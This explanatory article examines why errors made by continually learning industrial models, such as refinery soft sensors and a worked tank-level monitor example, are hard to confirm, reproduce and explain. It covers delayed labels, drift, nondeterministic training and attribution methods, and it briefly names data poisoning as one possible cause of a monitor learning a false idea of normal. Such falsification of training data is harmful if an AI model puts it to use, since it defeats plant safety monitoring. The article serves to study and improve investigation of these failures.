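# Why errors of continually learning AI systems in industry are hard to verify and trace to a cause

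## Continually learning systems and where industry uses them

Refineries, factories, waterworks and power plants use machine-learning models to estimate quantities that are hard to measure, to inspect products, to predict when a machine will need repair and to flag readings that look abnormal. Many of these models stop learning once engineers install them. Others keep learning from plant data because the plant changes. Catalysts age, plants switch suppliers and workers replace pumps, so a model trained only on old data fits the plant less and less well.

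Continued learning makes errors harder to investigate. By the time anyone looks into a mistake, training on later data may have changed the model that made it. The mistake may also come from data that misrepresent the process, either because of how the plant sampled or measured it or because an intruder changed the data, since training works the same way on bad data as on good.

### Models, parameters and updates

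A model here is a formula that turns inputs, such as temperatures and pressures, into an output, such as an estimated concentration. The numbers inside the formula are its parameters. A straight-line fit has two, and a deep neural network may have millions. Training means choosing the parameters so that the outputs come close to the right answers in a set of examples. An update changes the parameters of a model already in service by training it on new data. Continual learning is the practice of making such updates, whether after every observation or on a schedule.

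Researchers often use the term "continual learning" more narrowly. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for methods that try to keep old knowledge while adding new. It classifies methods that adapt fast and let old knowledge go as streaming machine learning. Both kinds overwrite parameters, which matters to anyone who later needs the old ones.

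Engineers train and validate a fixed model once and then leave its parameters unchanged. Scheduled retraining replaces the parameters at intervals. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) gives two common arrangements for models in process plants. One is daily or weekly retraining, used where the process shifts slowly. The other is triggered retraining, which starts when, for example, a measure of error stays above a threshold for several periods in a row.

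A model can also learn after each observation. It makes an estimate, the true value arrives, and training on that pair changes the parameters before the next estimate. Cossu and colleagues call this test-then-train. A plant that takes two laboratory samples a day would go through 730 versions of the model a year. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), goes further and argues for a learner whose own algorithm determines when and how it changes, without human intervention.

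A newer kind of system learns from stored notes and never updates in this strict sense. *Learning on the Job* (2026) is about agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Their parameters stay frozen, and feedback from their work goes into a store of notes that they consult on later tasks. If such an agent's behaviour changed, an investigator who compared its parameters from before and after would find them identical, because the change is in the notes.

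### Concept drift

The usual way to describe what a plant's data look like is a probability distribution, P(X,Y), which gives how often each combination of inputs X and true answer Y occurs. Concept drift is a change in that distribution over time, so that what the model learned earlier fits less well. The distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

The first factor, P(X), gives how often each set of inputs occurs. The second, P(Y|X), gives how likely each answer is for a given set of inputs. Suppose a model estimates a concentration from temperature and pressure. If the plant starts to run hotter than it ever has, P(X) changes, though the chemistry may not have changed. If the plant switches to a different feedstock, the same temperature and pressure may go with a different concentration, and then P(Y|X) has changed. Cossu and colleagues call the first case virtual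 drift and the second real drift. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case data drift and reserves "concept drift" for the second.

Real and virtual drift call for different responses. After real drift, part of what the model learned is wrong, and the model will keep making errors if it retains that part. After virtual drift, what the model learned is still right but may not cover the new inputs well enough. Rajput and colleagues give an example in which the inputs shift but the old classifier still sorts them correctly, so an alarm based on inputs alone would trigger unnecessary retraining. Cossu and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the inputs become concentrated in a region where the model had few examples and had learned only a rough approximation. The model then gets worse even though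 the true relation between inputs and outputs has not changed.

Drift can be abrupt, alternate for a while between old and new conditions, or build up in small steps. Rajput and colleagues describe this last kind as hard to detect.

P(X,Y) here is the distribution of the recorded data. It changes when a sensor slowly clogs, when the feedstock changes, or when someone alters the records, and an algorithm that adapts to drift adapts to all three.

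### From the sensor to the model

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers commonly divide it into layers using the Purdue model. Level 0 contains sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors. Controllers at level 1 read the sensors and operate the actuators. A supervisory system at level 2 gathers the values from a whole line or unit and shows them to operators. Level 3 includes the historian, the database that stores the plant's sensor readings and machine states over time. Business networks are above level 3. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, shows where AI fits in these layers.

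A level reading therefore travels from gauge to controller to supervisory system to historian, and a model that learns from plant history usually learns from the historian. The model's output then goes back down to an operator's screen or into a control loop. CISA lists models at several of these points: small pre-trained models that run inside some modern controllers, models that check supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble, and models that predict maintenance needs from historian data. The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how many plants use any of them.

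The values are usually processed before they reach the model. *Data-Based Design of Multi-Model Inferential Sensors* (2023) uses data from the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava, where sensors on one unit report every minute. The researchers replaced these readings with half-hour averages to reduce noise. The true answers come separately from the laboratory, which analyses the product about once a day. Two years of operation gave 27,324 averaged input records and 621 laboratory results. The process industries normally have far fewer answers than inputs, so each answer has a large effect on an update.

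### Soft sensors

The best-documented industrial use is the soft sensor, a model that uses easy measurements to estimate a quantity that plants cannot measure directly or often enough. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes how plants install one. Engineers choose the inputs with help from people who know the process. They then clean the historical data, train the model and test it on data held back from training. If it passes, they put it into the control system and watch it for a time. If its estimates are poor, they first check the inputs for problems, such as a failed sensor, and only then retrain the model or change the method. A soft sensor that keeps giving reasonable results can eventually serve as a measuring device in a control loop.

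After that, its accuracy tends to decay. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, list sensor drift, feedstock changes, maintenance and changes of control policy as causes. They note that new sampling, laboratory work and retraining can take hours or days, during which biased estimates can affect control and alarms. Plants can retrain, but Lawrence and colleagues report that a bias update, which shifts the soft sensor's output towards the latest laboratory results, is more popular. The shift is a single parameter, so this is about the smallest update possible.

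A bias update is often enough. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) reports tests on a refinery's cracking unit, in which operating conditions appeared to change considerably near the end. The predictions of all the advanced soft sensors drifted away from the measurements, while those of a simpler reference sensor stayed close to them. The researchers thought a bias update would probably correct the advanced sensors. Slovnaft's sensor on the unit described above has one input, which operators and engineers chose from experience. A preference for simple sensors makes sense if maintenance is the main burden, and a survey cited in *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) found that the most pressing problem with industrial soft sensors was maintaining the models, rather than making them accurate.

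For some processes, though, a fixed model is not adequate. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (Khuat, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the biotechnology company CSL on bioreactors, vessels in which living cells make drugs. The models estimated glucose, lactate and ammonium from Raman spectra, which are measurements of how the culture scatters light. An instrument recorded spectra about every 50 minutes, while laboratory values came twice a day. The team compared fixed models with the same models updated either once a day at a set hour or as soon as each laboratory value arrived. They expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of the true values.

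In the first run, a mishap during feeding pushed glucose to about four times its normal level. A model trained on 34 earlier runs had a glucose error of 7.0 per cent without retraining, 2.1 per cent with daily retraining and 2.0 per cent with immediate retraining. In a later run with a new culture medium and feeding plan, the corresponding model for ammonium had an error of 37 per cent without retraining, 5.9 per cent with daily retraining and 4.2 per cent with immediate retraining. Daily retraining therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement that immediate retraining did. The study covers only three runs and relies on accurate laboratory values. Khuat and colleagues point out that trained operators had checked these values, which made learning from single measurements less risky.

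Just-in-time learning, one of the methods in that study, keeps a library of past data instead of a standing model. For each new spectrum, the program picks the 30 most similar past samples, trains a small model on them, uses it for one estimate and discards it. After an error, investigators therefore have no current model to examine, only a library that has probably grown since. According to Lawrence and colleagues, most adaptive soft sensors in the research literature follow a just-in-time strategy.

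### Inspection, maintenance, attack detection and accelerators

Outside soft sensors, the evidence is mostly about what could work. Visual inspection systems compare pictures of products with what good products look like, and the range of products changes. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for this task, feeds detectors one component or dataset after another to imitate a changing production line. It leaves out new cameras, changing quality standards and slow shifts in how people label defects. *InCLAD* warns against taking good scores as a sign that a system is ready for deployment, and warns that continual systems can accumulate errors if nobody carefully monitors changes in production.

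*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) compares three ways of running a quality model for arc welding on a changing sequence of welds. The first model was fixed, which the paper describes as common industrial practice. It declined steadily and performed worst of the three. The second was updated continually on a mix of old and new examples. The third was updated only when incoming data looked unlike anything in its training set, and after a period of poorer performance it ended up doing about as well as the second.

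Maintenance prediction has a particular need for later learning because the conditions a model has to recognise may not yet have occurred when engineers first train it. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) tests this situation with data from 270 ultrasonic welds, made with new, worn and damaged tools and recorded on production equipment. The damaged-tool examples arrive only after the base model has been trained. This is still a research set-up, with 30 welds in each category.

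CISA lists the detection of anomalies and threats, such as faults or attacks in control networks, among the uses of AI. It advises operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, but this advice is not evidence that they do. A detector updated this way has to learn what is normal from the same data in which it is meant to find anomalies.

Rajput and colleagues, who work at or with American accelerator laboratories, write that few of the many models developed for particle accelerators have been deployed and fewer still have stayed in long-term use, which they blame on drift. Some drift has measured causes, such as a changed magnet setting, which a model can take as an extra input, but other causes go unrecorded. Operators of the SPEAR3 accelerator, for example, repeatedly had to retune the beam's orbit. An investigation found that the changes most closely matched readings from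 an ambient temperature sensor, which suggests that parts of the machine were expanding and contracting. Rajput and colleagues also describe one controller that continues to learn while in use. It holds the beam at the right size as equipment along the beam's path changes, and further training adjusts its base model to new conditions. The model only has to match the machine as it is now, so the task gives no reason to keep the earlier version.

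### How common learning after deployment is

Most of the figures come from surveys of people who build machine-learning systems in all sectors, and the respondents were volunteers. In early 2022, Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues asked whether organisations followed established practices for running models in production, giving an automated retraining pipeline as the example (*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, 2024). About 71 per cent of the 168 who answered said no, though some of those organisations may retrain by hand. People interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) retrained models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and the interval differed between models in the same company.

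Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, found that 77 per cent of 91 practitioners monitor their systems in production, and that retraining is a common response to drift. Only one respondent named tracking model versions and updates as a monitoring priority, although an investigator would want that record first. The questionnaire did not list this option, so the respondent had to write it in, and the true number may well be higher.

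The best count for process plants comes from Lawrence and colleagues, who reviewed publications on soft sensors from 2015 to 2023 and found that fewer than a third of the soft sensors were adaptive. Of the 534 publications they classified by type of evidence, 414 used industrial data and 13 reported actual industrial use. Lawrence and colleagues concede that companies do not publish everything they run, so the real number of installations must be larger. Still, the evidence indicates that industrial models are usually fixed, or corrected or retrained by someone now and then, and that learning after every observation is much more common in papers than in plants. Small automatic adjustments, such as a moving baseline or a bias correction, are easy to overlook in such counts, but they are enough to cause the problems described below.

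### A tank that overfills

A simple, invented example of a continually learning system is a monitor that checks a tank's gauge. Each night a metered volume of liquid brings the tank to the same true level, and the gauge reports that level. The monitor raises an alarm if the reading differs by more than 20 mm from the mean of the previous 30 nights' readings. This mean is the monitor's only learned parameter, and the monitor updates it every night by adding the newest reading and dropping the oldest.

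From day 1 the reported level falls by 1 mm a day, while the true level after each filling stays the same. No alarm sounds, because the mean falls with the readings. On day 200 the gauge reads 200 mm too low, and the controller, which relies on it, overfills the tank.

Three causes could each have left the same 200 numbers in the historian. Deposits may have built up on the sensor and lowered its reading a little every day. The process itself may have changed in a way that the gauge measures incorrectly. For example, if the gauge infers level from pressure and the liquid has become less dense, the gauge will report a lower level for the same depth. Or somebody may have falsified the readings. If they did so to make the monitor learn a false idea of normal, it was poisoning, the falsification of training data for an attacker's purpose.

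An inquiry into the overfilling has to answer three questions that are easily confused. The first, verification, is whether an error occurred. Investigators need to establish whether the reported level was wrong, by how much, and whether the monitor failed or did exactly what its rule prescribed. That takes some knowledge of the true level from a source other than the gauge. The second, explanation, is what the model responded to. The monitor compared one reading with one mean, and the difference was under 20 mm. This explanation would be the same whether the gauge was fouled, the liquid was lighter or someone had forged the readings. The third, tracing, is why the model had come to respond that way. To answer it, investigators have to go back through the nightly updates to the readings that lowered the mean, and then to whatever made those readings fall.

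## Why an error is hard to confirm and reproduce

### Outcomes that arrive late

To confirm that a model made an error, someone has to compare its output with what happened. Plants often can't do this right away. Most of a soft sensor's estimates have no matching laboratory measurement, and the measurements for the rest arrive hours later. If the model updates every hour and a laboratory result takes six hours, the model will have changed six times before anyone learns that the estimate was wrong.

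Much of the research on learning from data streams leaves out this wait. Test-then-train supplies each true answer before the next input arrives, and according to *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), methods for adapting to drift make the same assumption, both when they detect drift and when they update. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023), Csaba, Zhang and colleagues gave their models the current inputs at each step, but only the true answers from a fixed number of steps earlier. Accuracy fell markedly when the delay was long. Existing methods that also learned from the newest inputs, without their answers, did no better than simply training on the late answers. A method that favoured stored examples resembling the newest inputs recovered the lost accuracy. Late answers can therefore cause errors as well as conceal them, because each update fits the model to the process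 as it was some time ago.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, separate lateness from absence. Each case k has a delay Δ, and an indicator A that equals 1 if anyone ever finds out the outcome and 0 if nobody does. At time t an evaluator knows the outcome of case k only if

$$k + \Delta_k \le t \quad \text{and} \quad A_k = 1$$

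Scoring a model only on cases with confirmed outcomes can be misleading. In one simulated run, positive outcomes took 60 steps to confirm and negative ones took 5. The model's recall (the share of actual positives it caught) was 0.859 on the confirmed cases and 0.711 on all cases. But over 200 runs on another simulated stream with the same average delays, the two figures differed by only 0.003 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.066. Delay alone seems to make any single figure unreliable without consistently raising or lowering it. Outcomes that never arrive distort the results much more.

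### When acting on an alarm destroys the evidence

If a model predicts that a bearing will fail and the plant replaces it, nobody will ever know whether the bearing would have failed. Engineers can cut it open and look for wear, but they can't tell when it would have broken. If the bearing breaks without an alarm, the model's error is obvious.

Replacing bearings before they fail can make a model's recall look lower than it is. Suppose 100 bearings are going to fail and the model raises an alarm for 80 of them, so its recall is 80 per cent. The plant replaces 72 of those 80 and leaves the other 8, chosen at random, running under close watch. It then records 8 predicted failures and 20 missed ones, so recall appears to be 8 out of 28, or 29 per cent. If the plant replaced all 80, it would record only the 20 misses, and recall would appear to be zero.

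Prati and de Faria simulated this arrangement, with outcomes known for every case the model passed but only for a random tenth of those it flagged. Measured recall was too low by 0.43 on average. One remedy is to count each checked case ten times, since it represents ten flagged cases. In the bearing example, this turns the 8 observed failures back into 80. The remedy works on average, but its results vary widely when there are few checks. The evaluator also has to know the probability that a flagged case is checked, as a plant would if it chose bearings at random.

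Another remedy fills in each missing outcome with a probability estimated from the cases whose outcomes are known. Prati and de Faria tested this on a stream of real card payments from which they artificially withheld outcomes, and it reduced the error in recall from 0.43 to 0.01. When they also delayed the outcomes, an error of 0.14 remained. Nobody can test whether the filled-in probabilities are right if no flagged cases are checked, as in a plant that replaces every suspect bearing. None of these experiments used plant data.

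Early replacement also distorts estimates of how long parts last. An observation is censored if it ends before the event of interest, and *RULSurv* (2024), a study of predicting the remaining life of ball bearings, describes censored observations as common in industry. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) considers plants that replace whole groups of machines at fixed intervals. Long-lived machines are the most likely to still be running at the replacement date, so a dataset of observed failures contains too many short lives, and a plant that relies on it may replace machines too often. The usual correction, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, counts each removed machine among the survivors up to the day of its removal. It assumes that removal is unrelated to the machine's condition. This is reasonable when machines are replaced on a fixed schedule, but not when they are removed because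 of an alarm that can identify machines close to failure.

Medical researchers have studied the problem more closely, because hospitals use alerts to decide whom to treat. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, give each patient two potential outcomes, one without the intervention, Y(0), and one with it, Y(1). If f(X) is 1 when the model raises an alert and 0 when it does not, the outcome that anyone observes is

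$$Y = Y^{(0)}\,(1 - f(X)) + Y^{(1)}\,f(X)$$

Whether an alert was correct depends on Y(0), the outcome without intervention, which cannot be observed once someone has acted on the alert. Records from before the alerts began contain Y(0), and counting the correct alerts the model would have given on them yields an upper limit on the number of bad outcomes it could prevent. This is useful for a model that makes one prediction per patient, but when a model predicts repeatedly, each intervention changes all later measurements. Ten successive chances to raise an alert allow 2^10, or 1,024, different histories, and the old records contain only the one without alerts.

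According to Schuler and colleagues, the best remedy is a randomised trial that suppresses the alerts for a control group. In a plant, this would mean letting some suspect machines keep running, which is acceptable for a spare pump but not for a pressure vessel. Even where such a trial is possible, it would measure only the average effect of the alarms. Investigators looking into a particular alarm would still have to infer whether the bearing would have failed from its wear and its readings.

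Routine performance monitoring does not solve this problem. If alarms lead to good maintenance, the bearings with alarms stop failing and the alarms look false, so a useful model can score worse after installation than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves, for medical treatment, that a better or worse score after deployment does not show whether the model helps or harms. According to *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), evaluators first have to define the causal effect they want to monitor, since that determines whether ordinary records are enough or they need an experiment.

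### The order of the data

Suppose that investigators have confirmed an error and now want to rebuild the model that made it. Most training methods change the parameters by some version of one rule:

$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \eta\,\nabla L$$

Here w(t) is the parameters after t updates, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the newest data. The gradient ∇L points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the step size.

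Take a model with a single parameter that tries to match each new value x. With the loss L = ½(x − w)², the gradient is w − x, and with η = 0.5 the rule becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.5\,(x - w)$$

Suppose each update moves a model's parameter w halfway to the newest data value. Starting from 0, the values 10 and 20 move w to 5 and then to 12.5. In the opposite order, they move w to 10 and then leave it at 10. The results differ because the later value has a weight of 0.5 and the earlier one 0.25, so the dataset alone does not determine the model.

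Plants can easily lose track of the order in which a model learned from its data. The laboratory result for a sample drawn at 8:00 may arrive at 14:00, after a faster instrument has delivered the result for a sample drawn at noon. The model then learns from the noon sample first. If the plant's data historian stores results by sampling time, an investigator who replays the records in that order will get a different model, even though every value is correct.

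### Random choices and rounding

Much training is also random by design. Programs shuffle their examples and, when they mix old examples with new ones, usually draw the old ones at random. A number called a seed starts the random-number generator. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed gives the same draws only within one platform. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip produce three different sequences from the same seed.

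Rounding causes a subtler difference. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into many parts and combine them in an order that depends on the chip. For some operations, the order also varies between runs on the same chip.

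The experiments in *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) show how this happens in a system that keeps learning. The model proposes molecules, other software scores them, and the model updates on the scores. The researchers report that their seeds do not control rounding on the graphics chip, the order in which scores come back, or the order in which batches of data reach the training program. They left the chip's deterministic mode off because it is slower and would have distorted their timings. Instead, they report averages over five seeds, which is a sensible way to judge a method but does not give an investigator the particular model they want to examine.

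How serious this is depends on what the plant recorded and how sensitive the model is. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) presents the more optimistic view that training with fixed seeds and deterministic settings is repeatable on a given platform and software release, though generally not across different chips or versions. It cites earlier work that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also obtained bit-identical results when it repeated training in a matching environment from the saved states of the random-number generator and the training algorithm.

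Exact replay on different hardware is also possible. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and every batch, so that anyone could repeat a single training step of their language model on a home computer and get the same bits. But their training ran about five times slower than an optimised ordinary version on the same six machines. They work for Gensyn, which owns the software, though they also publish the unfavourable timings. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a graphics chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, but the investigator must know which chip did the original work, so a plant that has replaced its server and kept no record of the old one could not use it. Hardware is hardly a concern for a soft sensor with one input and a straight-line fit.

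If exact replay fails, the rebuilt model may still be close to the original. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested how far small differences grow by partly training a neural network, copying it, changing the copy slightly and training both on the same data with the same random choices. Early in training, changing a single parameter was enough to send the two networks to different solutions. This effect faded quickly as training continued, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. An update to a deployed model starts from a trained network, so a rounding difference in one update will probably stay small. However, the experiments do not settle what happens over hundreds of updates on changing data, and stability varied greatly between tasks.

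A close copy may still disagree about the one case under investigation. If a model stops a line whenever its score exceeds 0.5, a copy that scores the case 0.4999 instead of 0.5001 will let the line run. Engineers call such changes between versions churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it can occur even between models trained on the same dataset, if the training involves chance. Investigators can train several copies to see how much chance matters. If all of them repeat the error, bad luck in training is an unlikely explanation. If three out of twenty do, chance probably played a part, and investigators cannot tell from the copies what the original did. Even one extra copy helps identify outputs that are likely to change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that disagreement between models trained on resampled versions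 of the same chemistry data predicted which outputs would change after retraining better than a single model's own uncertainty did.

### Deleted data and forgetting

All these methods need the original data, but streaming methods often work under rules that prevent anyone from keeping the data. Under the usual constraints, as Cossu and colleagues describe them, the program processes each data point once, and its memory has to grow more slowly than the stream. Some methods keep only a sliding window of recent samples. Once an update's data have left the window, the investigator cannot repeat the update unless another copy of the data exists, even if the arithmetic can be reproduced exactly. The investigator then has to rely on a stored checkpoint, if there is one.

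Forgetting, the loss of earlier learning through later updates, makes it unreliable to check a past error by giving the current model the old input. Suppose the one-parameter model above has settled at 10, the right value for feedstock A, and the plant switches to feedstock B, for which the right value is 20. The model's first estimate for B is 10, a serious error. After ten updates on B, the parameter has reached 19.99, so an investigator who repeats the test on B finds almost no error. If the investigator tests the model on A instead, it is wrong by nearly 10, although the version that the plant used for A was right.

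Larger models can hold more than one value, but their tasks share parameters, so an update for one task can worsen performance on another. Cossu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability, the ability to remember, and plasticity, the ability to learn. After real drift, forgetting is desirable, so a model that is working properly may have lost the information investigators need. If old conditions return, forgetting is itself a fault, and Rajput and colleagues list it as a limitation of particle accelerator controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

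### How long a test result lasts

Engineers could avoid some of these inquiries by showing in advance that a model rarely fails. Suppose they want to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999 to the power n. For 95 per cent confidence that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

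$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore enough, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. The trials have to be independent and typical of later use. A thousand readings from one quiet afternoon provide much less evidence than a thousand independent, typical trials.

The result applies only to the model that was tested. A plant with two laboratory results a day needs a little over four years to collect 2,995 of them. If the model updates after each result, each version is tested only once before it is replaced. Engineers can pool the trials, but the pooled figure describes the average performance of all these versions under past conditions, so it could look excellent even if the latest update had ruined the current model.

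Repeating every test after every update would take too much work, so researchers look for ways to reuse earlier results. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares the old model with the new one on the same inputs. Where both give the same output, the update has not changed accuracy, whatever the true answer is, so engineers need true answers only where the outputs differ. Under realistic updates, the models agree on 80 to 99.9 per cent of inputs, and 98 per cent of the harmless updates in the experiments passed without any new true answers. The method suits a classifier that sorts welds into good and bad. It is much less useful for a soft sensor, because almost any update slightly changes the numerical estimate for nearly every input. Passing also means only that the new model is no worse than the old one, which may have been poor.

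Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that a model's output stays within set limits for every input in a given range. A verifier for neural networks commonly divides the range into pieces and calculates a bound on the output for each piece. If a bound is too loose, the verifier divides that piece again. After a small update to the model, incremental verification keeps the finished division and recalculates the bounds, which saves much of the search for a suitable division.

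Suppose, for example, that a model's output is 4.7 times an input between 0 and 10, and a proof guarantees that the output never exceeds 50. The largest possible output is 47. If an update raises the coefficient by at most 0.2, the largest output is at most 49, and the old proof still holds. A second update of the same size could raise it to 51, so the engineers need a new calculation. If the coefficient has reached 5.1, the output can exceed 50. In a deep network, a change in one layer passes through all the later ones, so the bounds are looser and the margin is used up sooner. Incremental verification is most helpful where updates are small and rare, but continual learning makes many updates, and drift may push them all in the same direction.

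A proof about the model alone also cannot establish that its estimates are correct. Engineers could prove that the tank monitor always follows its alarm rule, and the proof would hold after every nightly update, but the tank could still overfill if the monitor's estimates were wrong.

### Why the tank monitor stays silent

The gauge's reading falls by 1 mm a night from day 1. On night t it is t mm below its original value. Once 30 drifting nights fill the window, the previous 30 readings are between t − 1 and t − 30 mm below the original value, and their mean is t − 15.5 mm below it. The difference between the reading and the mean is then

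$$t - (t - 15.5) = 15.5 \text{ mm}$$

Once the window fills, the monitor calculates the same difference every night because the night number cancels out. The gauge is wrong by 31 mm on night 31 and by 200 mm on night 200, but the difference is 15.5 mm on both nights. Before the window fills, the difference is smaller, at 1 mm on the first night and 8.5 mm on the tenth. The alarm sounds only when the difference exceeds 20 mm, so it never sounds, however large the total error becomes.

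For a drift of d mm a night and a window of n nights, the difference settles at d(n + 1)/2. With a 30-night window and a limit of 20 mm, a steady drift slower than about 1.29 mm a night never triggers the alarm. If the drift is 1 mm a night, lengthening the window to 60 nights would raise the difference towards 30.5 mm and trigger the alarm on night 26, but the monitor would also take twice as long to adjust to a legitimate change. A fixed reference from before day 1 would trigger the alarm on night 21.

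A sudden fault does set off the alarm, but only briefly. If the gauge's reading drops by 25 mm overnight and stays there, the alarm sounds for six nights. By the seventh, the window includes six of the low readings and the difference has fallen to exactly 20 mm, so the alarm stops even though the gauge is still 25 mm wrong.

The monitor's behavior is easy to reproduce in this example. The historian has every reading and the rule is deterministic, so an investigator with a spreadsheet can recalculate all 200 nights and get the same result, no alarm, each time. This shows that the monitor followed its rule. An independent measurement, such as a dipstick reading on day 200, would reveal the 200 mm error on that day, but not when the error began or how large it was on day 120. Establishing that would require independent records from the earlier nights, such as the metered volumes.

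## Explaining the decisions of a model that keeps changing

Once investigators have confirmed an error and recovered the model that made it, they usually want to know which inputs produced it. Feature attribution explains a model's output by dividing it among the inputs. If a soft sensor reads 12 temperatures and pressures, feature attribution might assign most of a wrong estimate to one thermometer, which the investigators can then check first. But an explanation describes only one version of the model, so when the model learns continually, the next update can make the explanation out of date.

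### Dividing an output among the inputs

Most attribution methods remove an input by replacing its value with a neutral one, the baseline, and record how much the output changes. Suppose a model calculates 2a + b from two sensor readings, a and b, both readings are 3, and the baseline is zero. The output is 9. Setting a to zero lowers the output to 3, so a contributes 6, while setting only b to zero lowers it to 6, so b contributes 3.

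This simple method fails when inputs act together. If the model multiplies a by b, the output is again 9, but removing either input brings it to 0, so each seems to contribute the whole 9. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, avoids the double counting. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. If a comes first, it adds 0 and b then adds 9. If b comes first, the amounts are reversed, so each input gets 4.5. In symbols, the contribution of input i is

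$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S:\, i \notin S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\bigr]$$

Here D is the set of all d inputs, S is any group of inputs without i, and ν(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, where |S| is the number of inputs in S and n! is the number of ways to order n inputs. The contributions always add up to the output minus the baseline output. With 29 sensors there are 2^29 (about 537 million) groups, so programs sample some orderings at random.

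A program can't leave an input out, because the model's formula needs a number for it. Many programs fill in values from other records instead of a fixed baseline. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to choose these values. The interventional approach takes them from any recent record, while the observational approach takes them only from records that resemble the current one in the remaining inputs.

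The choice of approach can change which sensor an explanation identifies. Suppose a vessel has two thermometers that always agree, the model uses only thermometer A, and both read 10 degrees above average. The interventional approach assigns all 10 degrees to A. The observational approach assigns 5 to each, because B's reading reveals what A's must have been. Investigators who want to know which thermometer the model used need the interventional answer. But to compute it, the program has to test the model on combinations that the plant never produces, such as A hot and B cold, and the model may behave erratically on them. Muschalik and colleagues saw a similar difference on synthetic loan applications in which commission depended on salary. Commission mattered under the interventional approach but hardly at all under the observational one. They leave the choice to the user, so the record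 of an explanation should state which approach was used.

### Why an explanation belongs to one checkpoint

Suppose a model calculates its output from two sensor readings, a and b, and an update changes the formula from 2a + b to a + 2b. If both sensors read 3, the output is 9 before and after the update, but the contributions of a and b change from 6 and 3 to 3 and 6. If the error happened before the update and investigators explain the current model, they will inspect sensor b first, although the old model relied mostly on a. Comparing the two outputs for this input would not reveal the change. The investigators need a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model from when it made the error.

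Interpreting each sensor's contribution to a model's output also requires knowing the baseline, which is the set of readings that the current ones are compared with. Suppose a model computes 2a + b, and sensors a and b both read 3. If the baseline is 2 for a and 0 for b, then a contributes 2 and b contributes 3, so b appears to matter more. Some programs calculate the baseline from recent averages, so it changes as the plant does, even when the model stays the same.

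Haug and Zürn (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, work out when an explanation has to change. For most attribution methods, the output of the model at time t is the baseline output plus the contributions:

$$f_t(x) = \phi_t^0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi_t^j(x)$$

If an update changes the output for an input x, then the baseline output or at least one contribution must have changed too. But contributions can change without changing the output, as both did in the example above. Haug and Zürn also give the real case of a model trained on 315 people's answers to an IQ test. The contributions changed drastically as the test moved through four blocks of tasks.

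They argue that recalculating every past explanation after every update would take too much computing time. This is a problem for routine monitoring, but much less so for an inquiry into one error, because investigators with the right checkpoint can spend as long as they need on a single explanation. If the plant kept no checkpoint, explanations calculated at the time may be the only remaining evidence of what the model relied on. Several methods produce such explanations continuously.

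### Running estimates of importance

iSAGE estimates how much each input has recently contributed to a model's accuracy. For each new record, the program needs the inputs, the true answer and the current model. It puts the inputs in a random order and starts from the model's average output. It then reveals the inputs one by one, filling in the rest from a store of recent records, and measures how much the loss falls each time. If Δ is the fall when input i is revealed, the running estimate moves a small step towards it:

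$$\phi_t(i) = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1}(i) + \alpha\,\Delta_t(i)$$

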